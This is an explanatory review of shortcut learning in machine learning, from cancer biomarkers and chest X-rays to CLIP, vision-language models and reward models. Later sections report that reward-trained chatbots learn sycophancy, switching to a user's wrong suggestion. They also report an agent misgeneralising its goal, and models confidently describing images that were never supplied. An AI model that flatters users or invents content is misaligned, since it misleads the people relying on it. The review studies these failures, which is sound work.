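Cancer treatment often depends on *biomarkers*, such as a mutation in a particular gene or a receptor on the tumour's cells. Laboratories measure them with molecular tests or special stains. Many researchers have trained networks to predict biomarkers from the ordinary stained slides that pathologists already examine, which would be faster and cheaper. A study led from the University of Warwick, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026), tested such models on slides from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

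The main cue was the tumour's *grade*, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. Some mutations are more common in high-grade tumours, so a network can predict them fairly well by recognising the grade rather than any effect of the mutation itself. Other biomarkers can serve as cues too. Colorectal tumours with *microsatellite instability* (MSI), a fault in DNA repair, often also have a mutation in the BRAF gene, so a network trained to find one may partly be detecting the other. MSI and BRAF mutations are treated with different drugs, so confusing them could lead to the wrong treatment.

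The researchers measured performance by *AUROC*, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½·P(s₊ = s₋)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In an invented example, suppose 75 of 100 high-grade tumours have a mutation, and 25 of 100 low-grade ones do. If a model uses grade alone as its score, a randomly chosen mutated tumour outscores a randomly chosen unmutated one with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and the two tie with probability 0.375. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75. Among high-grade tumours alone, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

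Dawood and colleagues therefore compared scores across all patients with scores within subgroups. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the replies to reviewers, one network predicted mutations in the TP53 gene with an AUROC of 0.86 across all endometrial cancers in the main collection, but 0.77 among high-grade ones. In a second collection, it scored 0.74 overall and 0.60 among high-grade tumours. A breast cancer model predicting TP53 mutations scored 0.84 when trained and tested on all grades together, while models trained and tested within a single grade scored about 0.73.

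The University of Warwick's press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, gives "accuracy scores of just over 80%" for AI on certain biomarkers and around 75% for tumour grade alone. The study measured AUROC, so these are probably AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.75, not percentages of patients classified correctly. On either measure, the network adds little to the tumour grade, which the pathologist already knows. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) also reports that models using only grade sometimes performed almost as well as the complex ones.

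One reviewer asked whether the choice of models caused the problem. Dawood and colleagues had used two common designs, and they added tests with TITAN, a network already trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. Its scores also fell within subgroups, even when a single model learned to predict all the biomarkers together. Another reviewer suspected differences between patient populations, so they repeated the breast cancer analysis with only the 717 White patients. The AUROC for predicting the oestrogen receptor was 0.85 overall but 0.66 for grade 1 tumours, so differences in race do not explain the drop.

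A lower score within one grade does not prove that a model relies on the wrong thing. If a mutation itself makes tumours more abnormal, comparing only tumours of the same grade removes part of the mutation's effect. The models trained within a single grade also had fewer patients to learn from. The second collection, where the association between grade and mutation was different, provides stronger evidence. One TP53 model scored 0.70 on high-grade endometrial tumours in the first collection and 0.36 in the second, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to TP53 mutations being more common in high-grade tumours in the first collection than in the second. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that responded only to grade would score 0.5 within a single grade. Some other difference between the collections, or chance in a small subgroup, must have contributed.

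Tumour grade does help predict mutations, but the strength of the association varies between groups of patients, and doctors already know the grade. Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models cannot replace molecular testing, though they could help decide which patients to test first. A 2026 review of 110 studies, *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, is more optimistic, finding that models can extract molecular information from ordinary slides. The two conclusions are compatible, because a network can extract information about a mutation by recognising the tumour's grade. Researchers have to test a network within subgroups to find out whether it has detected anything specific to the mutation, and Dawood and colleagues say that earlier studies typically did not do this.

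### Pneumonia and the hospital

In the best-known earlier case, the cue was the institution an X-ray came from, which also predicted the label in the collected data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

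A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on the Indiana images. When each training hospital was tested separately, it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images. Networks trained at only one of these hospitals scored 0.802 (Mount Sinai) and 0.750 (NIH) on their own patients, so combining the data hardly changed how well a network could tell which patients within a hospital had pneumonia. Most of the apparent gain came from comparing patients at one hospital with patients at the other. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

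The network could easily have learned to do this. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but it could also identify the source without them. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

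Zech and colleagues then tested the effect of data selection directly. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The table gives the AUROC of a network trained on each set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Tested on both hospitals | Tested on Indiana |
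|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on held-out images from the same hospitals. This is good evidence that the selection of patients inflated the score. The evidence that it also made the networks worse elsewhere is weaker, because the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia and each score in the last column is uncertain by about 0.1 either way. On the original data, the network trained at both hospitals did better in Indiana than the networks trained at only one (0.756 and 0.725), but these differences are also within the uncertainty.

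The researchers could not identify every difference between the hospitals. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, so technicians X-rayed them on the ward with portable machines. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images from the radiologists' reports also counted pneumonia as present when a report only raised it as a possibility. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may therefore come from the labels rather than the patients.

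Knowing the hospital helps predict the label in the combined data, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which of her patients at Mount Sinai has pneumonia. Training and using a model in the same hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' portable images apart every time. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could use the scanner as a cue.

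### COVID-19 and the source of the image

In 2020, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays had few images of infected patients. Many collected these from one source and images of uninfected people from another, so the source perfectly predicted the label. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, reports that most published papers used comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A network could do well on such data by telling children from adults.

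In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way as in these earlier papers. Their positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance also dropped by a large amount when networks were trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

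To find the cue, DeGrave and colleagues looked at which parts of the images most affected the networks' answers. These included the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the two sources. The researchers then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the networks' odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million (a change of 13.85 in log-odds) and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280 (−5.63). When they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, very few, if any, had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually were in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures describe single images, so they show that the markers and the patient's position can strongly affect the output, but not how large the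 effect is on average.

The researchers checked other explanations for the drop in performance. Much simpler models lost as much performance in the new hospitals, so the network's size did not explain the drop. The images taken from publications might have shown unusually clear signs of the disease, so the researchers tried counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs, but the drop remained.

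It is less certain how much the networks had learned about the disease itself. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, because the half that held up in new hospitals could also depend on shortcuts. They showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. This makes such shortcuts possible but does not prove that the COVID-19 networks used them. A separate method for finding differences between positive and negative images did pick out changes in the lungs, so the images contained real signs of the disease that a network could have learned.

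*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. A systematic review by Roberts and others, cited in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, concluded that none of the COVID-19 imaging models it examined had potential clinical use, because of flaws and biases in their methods. Unlike tumour grade, the style of a letter on an X-ray has no medical connection with the disease, and it predicted COVID-19 only because of how people had combined the images.

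### Two scanners of the same type

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested whether using the same type of machine everywhere avoids such cues. They studied photoacoustic imaging, in which a scanner sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue produces when it absorbs the light. Their images showed the calves of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, which reduces blood flow to the legs. The images came from two scanners of the same model at a hospital in Erlangen, Germany.

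The scanners left visible traces, including streaks from broken sensors and rings of noise. After the researchers corrected for these as well as they could, a network still identified the scanner with an AUROC of 1.0. It scored 0.98 when given only a square of tissue three millimetres wide, imaged at several wavelengths. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the scanner was far more available than the disease.

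The researchers then made training sets with different associations between scanner and disease. They measured the association by a coefficient φ. If each scanner contributes half the images and half of all the people are ill, φ is simply the difference between the two scanners' shares of ill people:

φ = P(ill | scanner 1) − P(ill | scanner 2)

At φ = 0.25, 62.5% of the people imaged with one scanner and 37.5% of those imaged with the other are ill. Bias was already evident at φ = 0.25 and φ = −0.25. A network trained at φ = −0.5 did well when the test data had the same association or a stronger one, but its AUROC fell steadily as the association weakened and then reversed. When the scanner perfectly predicted disease in the training data, the network's output depended only on the scanner. Networks trained on data with no association did about equally well on both scanners.

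The researchers created the associations themselves in a controlled demonstration, so this is not evidence of a failure in clinical use. The two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, one with European safety certification and one without, and identical versions might be harder to tell apart. But a moderate association could easily arise if hospitals with different patients pooled their images. Bender and colleagues add that even a single scanner changes over time as its sensors wear out. If a study images its patients first and its healthy volunteers months later, the wear could become a cue for health.

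### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A different problem arises when the cue is just as reliable in other hospitals. In a *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain to let it out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) found in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that most of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax in the data they studied showed a drain. A model performed far worse on cases without one than its overall score suggested. Diagnosis matters most for patients without a drain, because those with one have already been diagnosed and treated.

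This result alone does not establish that the model relied on drains. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, so the untreated cases may have been harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. In two collections of X-rays, models consistently predicted pneumothorax with more confidence when the image showed a drain. This held even for images labelled as having no pneumothorax, where the size of the pneumothorax cannot be the reason.

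The labels may have encouraged the models to use drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the labels in one of the most widely used collections of chest X-rays came from written reports, and that some images taken after treatment are still labelled positive. In such an image, the drain may be the clearest sign that the label is positive.

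Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model that relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs could do well even on data from new hospitals, because hospitals everywhere treat the condition with drains. The same model might miss the condition in an emergency department, where doctors have not yet diagnosed the patient and inserted a drain.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

The best-known example outside medicine also involves animals and their surroundings. In 2018, Sara Beery and colleagues studied photographs from *camera traps*, which biologists leave in one place to photograph passing animals. Photographs from the same camera therefore have much the same background. The researchers trained networks on images from some of the cameras, then tested them on new images from the same cameras and on images from other locations.

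The networks' error rate was more than twice as high at the new locations. Cropping the images to the animal reduced the errors in both tests, but the rate at new locations was still more than double, so the background is only part of the problem. Images from a new camera also differ in lighting, angle, distance and mix of species. Learning the mix of species helps at a familiar location, because an animal that often passes a camera is likely to pass it again, but it can cause errors elsewhere.

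Beery and colleagues also showed photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. It correctly labelled cows in a pasture, but for cows on a beach its top labels included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". The example consists of a few photographs chosen to illustrate the problem. The service's training data and methods were not public, so it is impossible to say whether the service had learned to use grass as a cue for cows or had seen too few cows in other places.

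## Do models trained on very large datasets still do this?

Most of the failures described so far come from models trained on images collected for a single task. Many current models learn instead from billions of captioned images or from much of the text on the web, and so much variety might remove the problem.

A larger dataset should help most when a smaller one would lack exceptions, such as wolves on grass. Twenty photographs can easily include none, but a billion will include many. In the Waterbirds experiments, even a small share of exceptions made a large difference.

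However, collecting more images in the same way doesn't change the proportions, as with the 2,000 selected photographs of wolves and huskies. The web also has its own selection effects. People photograph polar bears where they can find them, upload the pictures they like and caption them with whatever seems worth mentioning. Even camera settings vary with the topic, as they did in the subsets of LAION images.

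### Polar bears on grass

CLIP, which matches images with captions, is a good test case because OpenAI trained the original version on 400 million image-caption pairs. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with captions such as "a photo of a flamingo" and picks the closest match, so it needs no extra training on labelled animals. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on Waterbirds, CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. The second figure is within the range published for networks trained directly on the biased bird pictures. A modified version of CLIP trained on only 12 million pairs was less sensitive to the background, so the number of images cannot be the only factor.

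Waterbirds pictures are artificial, but Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from real photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one version of CLIP on the photographs, with 1,000 names to choose from. They kept 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. This version of CLIP recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

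This procedure guarantees a gap for the version of CLIP used to choose the photographs, so the other versions are a fairer test. They all did worse on the hard group too. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Training pairs | Easy group | Hard group | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (ViT-B/16) | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| Base (ViT-B/16) | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
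| Base (ViT-B/16) | Filtered, 2 billion | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | Filtered, 2 billion | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| Largest (ViT-bigG/14) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Five times as much data reduced the drop by less than two points. Stricter filtering of the same amount of data reduced it by almost six points, which suggests the choice of data matters more here than the quantity. A larger network also helped, though part of the gain came from better accuracy overall. The largest network still made about 1.9 times as many errors on the hard group as on the easy one, compared with 1.7 times for the base network trained on the same data. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold on a measure that accounts for overall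 accuracy.

Some of the hard photographs may be hard for other reasons. A vulture in a tree may be in shadow or partly behind branches, although the researchers discarded photographs in which the animal was largely hidden. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels also lost between 7.7 and 20.3 points on the hard group.

The ImageNet networks generally lost less accuracy than CLIP, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they are more robust to these backgrounds. But the researchers had chosen the backgrounds based on CLIP's errors, which favours the ImageNet networks. *From What to How* (2025), whose misleading images included 50 known artefacts, found CLIP more robust than simple classifiers. Which kind of model looks more robust may depend on which model's errors researchers used to build the test.

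Wang and colleagues tested whether captions keep a model from relying on the background, since a caption can name the background as well as the object. They fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each of nine classes had a particular background colour 80% of the time. Captions gave no meaningful protection compared with ordinary training on labels, even when they named the colour.

### Learning without labels

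*Unsupervised* learning finds structure in data without labels made for a particular task. Developers often fit small classifiers to a representation learned this way, so a misleading cue in the representation can affect many tasks.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested this with PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Like the COVID-19 studies of 2020, they combined chest X-rays from an online repository with others from the NIH, and they fitted a classifier to PubMedCLIP's representation of them. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but it wrongly labelled 40% of the repository's images without COVID-19 as showing the disease. The researchers then traced the similarity between pairs of images to pairs of regions within them. In the examples they show, PubMedCLIP represented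 two COVID-19 images as similar because both had writing on them.

General-purpose networks had similar faults. CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because both had a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two networks trained without captions, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck instead. But in photographs of fish, all three networks responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

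Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning method more than the data. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and writing and faces are useful for that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to recognise different crops of the same image, and a person in the middle makes this easy. The explanation is plausible, but comparing these networks doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data, because CLIP's training data also included captions.

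Their experiment with a much simpler model is more convincing on this point. The model detects manufacturing defects by measuring how far a photograph differs, pixel by pixel, from photographs of intact products. When the researchers changed only the resizing method, to one that produces smoother images, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%, because it had relied partly on fine detail that smoothing removes. Adding up absolute differences between pixels instead of squared ones made the loss of performance larger, and using fourth powers made it smaller. The photographs of intact products were the same each time, so this variation came from how the model measured difference.

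### Umbrellas and ski poles

Everyday associations can mislead newer systems that combine image recognition with a language model to answer questions about pictures. A model may answer that it is raining in a sunny scene because the picture contains an umbrella, or mistake a person out walking for a skier because of ski poles.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases among the 11,225 of 55,911 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. They asked GPT-4o which errors a misleading cue could explain, and human reviewers accepted 194. For each one, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

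All 15 models in the study did worse than guessing on the 124 original photographs. The best scored 37.9%, compared with 40.7% for guessing. On ordinary questions from the same collections, the models scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o had got all the original photographs wrong, so they are unusually hard, and models trained on similar data may well share its mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test for o3, a later OpenAI model that played no part in choosing the cases. It scored 50.0% on generated images with the cue and 85.5% on ordinary questions, though some of that gap may come from the images being artificial.

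The 124 cases make up about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share could be higher, because the procedure would have missed any cue that GPT-4o didn't suggest, but these results give no evidence that misleading cues explain most of its mistakes. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) used edited images to separate objects that usually occur together, and found that such associations affected every model it tested, to varying degrees.

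Fine-tuning on generated images with misleading cues raised a small open model's score from 35.2% to 78.4% on photographs with cues that were absent from its training. Its score on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. Yang and colleagues infer that the model had been using shortcuts to answer those questions too.

### Images that were never supplied

A model may not need the picture if the question and its possible answers reveal enough. In *Mirage*, a preprint led from Stanford University, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images they did not supply. The questions covered 20 categories, from X-rays to licence plates, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, read out a Texas licence plate and diagnosed a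 stroke from a brain scan. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

Describing an image that isn't there is a different fault from relying on snow. The benchmark results are closer to the subject. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six widely used tests of image understanding, with and without the images, and calculated

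mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The average mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, was between 70% and 80%. Some of this is due to lucky guesses. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of about 63%.

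The models beat chance on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images with options from A to E. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without them and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. This seems to contradict the preprint's claim that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

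Their clearest evidence of a misleading dataset comes from a small language model that cannot process images. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large dataset about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model must therefore have inferred many of the answers from patterns in the wording of the questions and options, which were the same in the training and held-out questions.

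Asadi and colleagues also tried to clean three of the benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions, but if each question had five options, three models guessing independently would remove about 49% of them. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4%, below chance. The filter tends to keep questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so the low score is partly a result of the filtering. The researchers advise using the cleaned tests only to compare the models used to filter them.

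Models may learn to neglect images because the text alone is often enough to predict the right answer in training. The researchers who suggest this did not test it by training models on different data, so it remains a hypothesis.

### Sentence form and topic

Language researchers had found the same weakness in their own benchmarks years earlier. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues gave a classifier only the second sentence. It chose the right label for about 67% of the examples in one standard dataset and 53% in another, compared with about a third for guessing, because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues in their choice of words. A year later, Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that models tend to assume that one sentence implies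 another if they share the same words, as if "The judge was praised by the lawyer" implied "The judge praised the lawyer".

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether modern language models rely on a subtler cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. They took 17 kinds of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and gave each kind its own sentence pattern. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 of these sentences and tested whether the models could complete the same kinds of fact in a pattern that belonged to another kind.

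| Model size (parameters) | Usual pattern | Pattern from another topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

The largest model lost the most accuracy. It also gave the original answer 93% of the time when key words in the usual pattern were replaced by their opposites, so the meaning of those words had little effect. Accuracy fell to 13% when random words filled the same pattern, so the pattern alone was not enough to produce the original answer. Earlier training on trillions of words did not protect any of the three models from a small, skewed dataset at the end of training.

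Shaib and colleagues have weaker evidence from models they did not train. They used questions from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions, and counted a wording as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words with synonyms to make variants of each wording. On one task, judging whether a message is positive or negative, GPT-4o scored 69% with variants of the familiar wordings and 36% with variants of the unfamiliar ones. A model that is sensitive to wording for any reason would show such a gap, because its own right and wrong answers defined the two groups. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, since they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2.

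### The coin at the end of the level

In *reinforcement learning*, a model called an agent learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labels. The rewards can leave unclear what the agent should pursue, just as labels can leave unclear whether a model should look at the wolf or the snow.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and enemies. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so going for the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill at the game.

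In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 different levels that varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. When the coin's position was random, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and it ran past coins that were not directly in its way. On its own, the 59.13% score could easily be mistaken for partial success.

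Varying the coin's position during training helps. In the original experiment, the more often the coin was placed randomly, the less often agents made the mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find them in the rest of it, so limited variation in position was enough.

### Answers that people prefer

Developers of chatbots often train them on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. If r is the score, a common form of reward model assumes

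P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the same function used in the wolf-and-husky classifier, applied to the difference between two scores. Any feature that correlates with being preferred can raise an answer's score, whether or not it makes the answer better.

Length is one such property. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the answers people choose tend to be longer, and that training a chatbot on a reward model greatly amplifies even a slight difference. But length is sometimes a valid cue, because some questions need long answers. In one study the paper cites, balancing the data by length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

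Models can also learn to agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal reward model, with unlimited data and no limits on what it can learn. If the raters favour answers that affirm the user's view, this model will give those answers higher scores. More comparisons from the same raters would therefore not solve the problem.

Real reward models sometimes favor a user's wrong suggestion over the correct answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added a wrong suggestion from a user to questions that a reward model had judged correctly, then measured how often the model switched to the suggested answer. In one family of models, the version with 0.6 billion parameters switched in 34–60% of cases across four sets of questions, and the version with 8 billion switched in 20–37%. The larger model switched less often on all four sets. Another model with 8 billion parameters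 switched in up to 76% of cases, which suggests that size is not the only influence.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three large collections of human comparisons, preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models overvalued jargon and vagueness far more than people did. Their preference for agreeable answers was closer to people's. So much of the preference for agreement may come from the raters, while the learning process exaggerates other weak cues in the data.

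### How recent are the models?

Of these studies, the mirage study tested the most recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro from late 2025, though newer ones have since appeared. The newest models in the SpuriVerse study, o3 and o4-mini, are from spring 2025. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP and early image-reading chatbots, Shaib and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and the CoinRun agents were small networks trained for one game. The figures on giving way to users come from open reward models, because the companies that make the leading chatbots generally keep theirs private. Applying the results on animal backgrounds, sentence patterns or coins to the newest models is therefore an extrapolation.

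## Can explanation methods show which cue a model uses?

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's prediction, produced by a separate method after the model is trained. If these explanations were reliable, people could find a misleading cue without guessing it in advance or collecting new test images. In the wolf-and-husky experiment, many more students mentioned snow after seeing LIME's explanations, but they already knew about spurious correlations. Explanations have done less well in tests where people had no reason to suspect a particular cue.

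### Hiding patches of a husky

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky on snow "wolf". LIME can explain this prediction without any access to the classifier's inner workings:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
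4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a simple formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches are visible.
6. It displays the patches that raise the probability of "wolf" the most.

The simple formula is g(z′) = w·z′. Here z′ is a list with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every hidden one, and w contains one weight for each patch. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

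L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The classifier's probability for a copy is f(z), and D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original photograph x, calculated from their pixel differences. The exponential kernel π_x(z) is the copy's weight, and σ controls how fast that weight falls with distance. A copy at distance σ counts 0.37 times as much as the original, and a copy at twice that distance counts less than 0.02 times as much. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of patches, ten in one of their examples, and then fit weights for those alone.

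Hiding one patch at a time would be simpler, but it can miss a cue that appears twice. For example, a classifier might give "wolf" a probability of 0.9 if it detects any snow and 0 if it detects none. If the husky stands between two patches of snow, hiding either one leaves the probability at 0.9. It drops to 0 only in copies of the image that hide both.

How much those copies count depends on σ. In a simplified version of this example, D² is the number of hidden patches, each combination of hidden patches occurs once, and the formula for g includes a constant. Each snow patch then gets the weight

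w = 0.9 · q, where q = e^(−1/σ²) / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

The weight is 0.39 with σ = 2 and 0.016 with σ = 0.5, although the classifier uses only snow. Both figures are correct, and the second is small because slight changes to this photograph have no effect. But a user who chose σ = 0.5 would see almost no sign of the snow. The explanation can also depend on how the user divides the image and how many patches they display.

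### Which explanations to read

Nobody can read an explanation for every prediction, so Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed a way to pick a few representative ones. For text, they give each word j an importance of

I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|)

where W_ij is the weight of word j in explanation i. A set of explanations *covers* a word if the word appears in at least one of them, and the set's score is the total importance of the words it covers. The method repeatedly adds the explanation that raises this score the most, until it reaches the number the person is willing to read. A message explained by the same header words as an earlier one adds nothing, so the method skips it. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible score.

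Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to choose explanations for images. The same word can occur in many messages, but a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether the method finds the features a model uses. The test used two kinds of classifier that people can read directly, decision trees and logistic regressions, trained on reviews of books and DVDs. Each classifier was limited to at most ten words per review, so the researchers knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of these words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect on the prediction.

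This is good evidence that LIME works on simple text classifiers. However, the measure doesn't penalise an explanation for including words the classifier ignored, and the researchers did not repeat the check on images.

In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning used explanations to improve the classifier that had learned to recognise atheism from message headers. In each of three rounds, they read ten explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers then removed those words and retrained the classifier, and its accuracy on web pages from other sources rose. Each round took them 3.6 minutes on average. The task was easier than judging a patch of pixels because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

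### A watermark on horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used explanations to find cues that nobody had planted. They compared a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for over a decade. Both models recognised horses with high accuracy.

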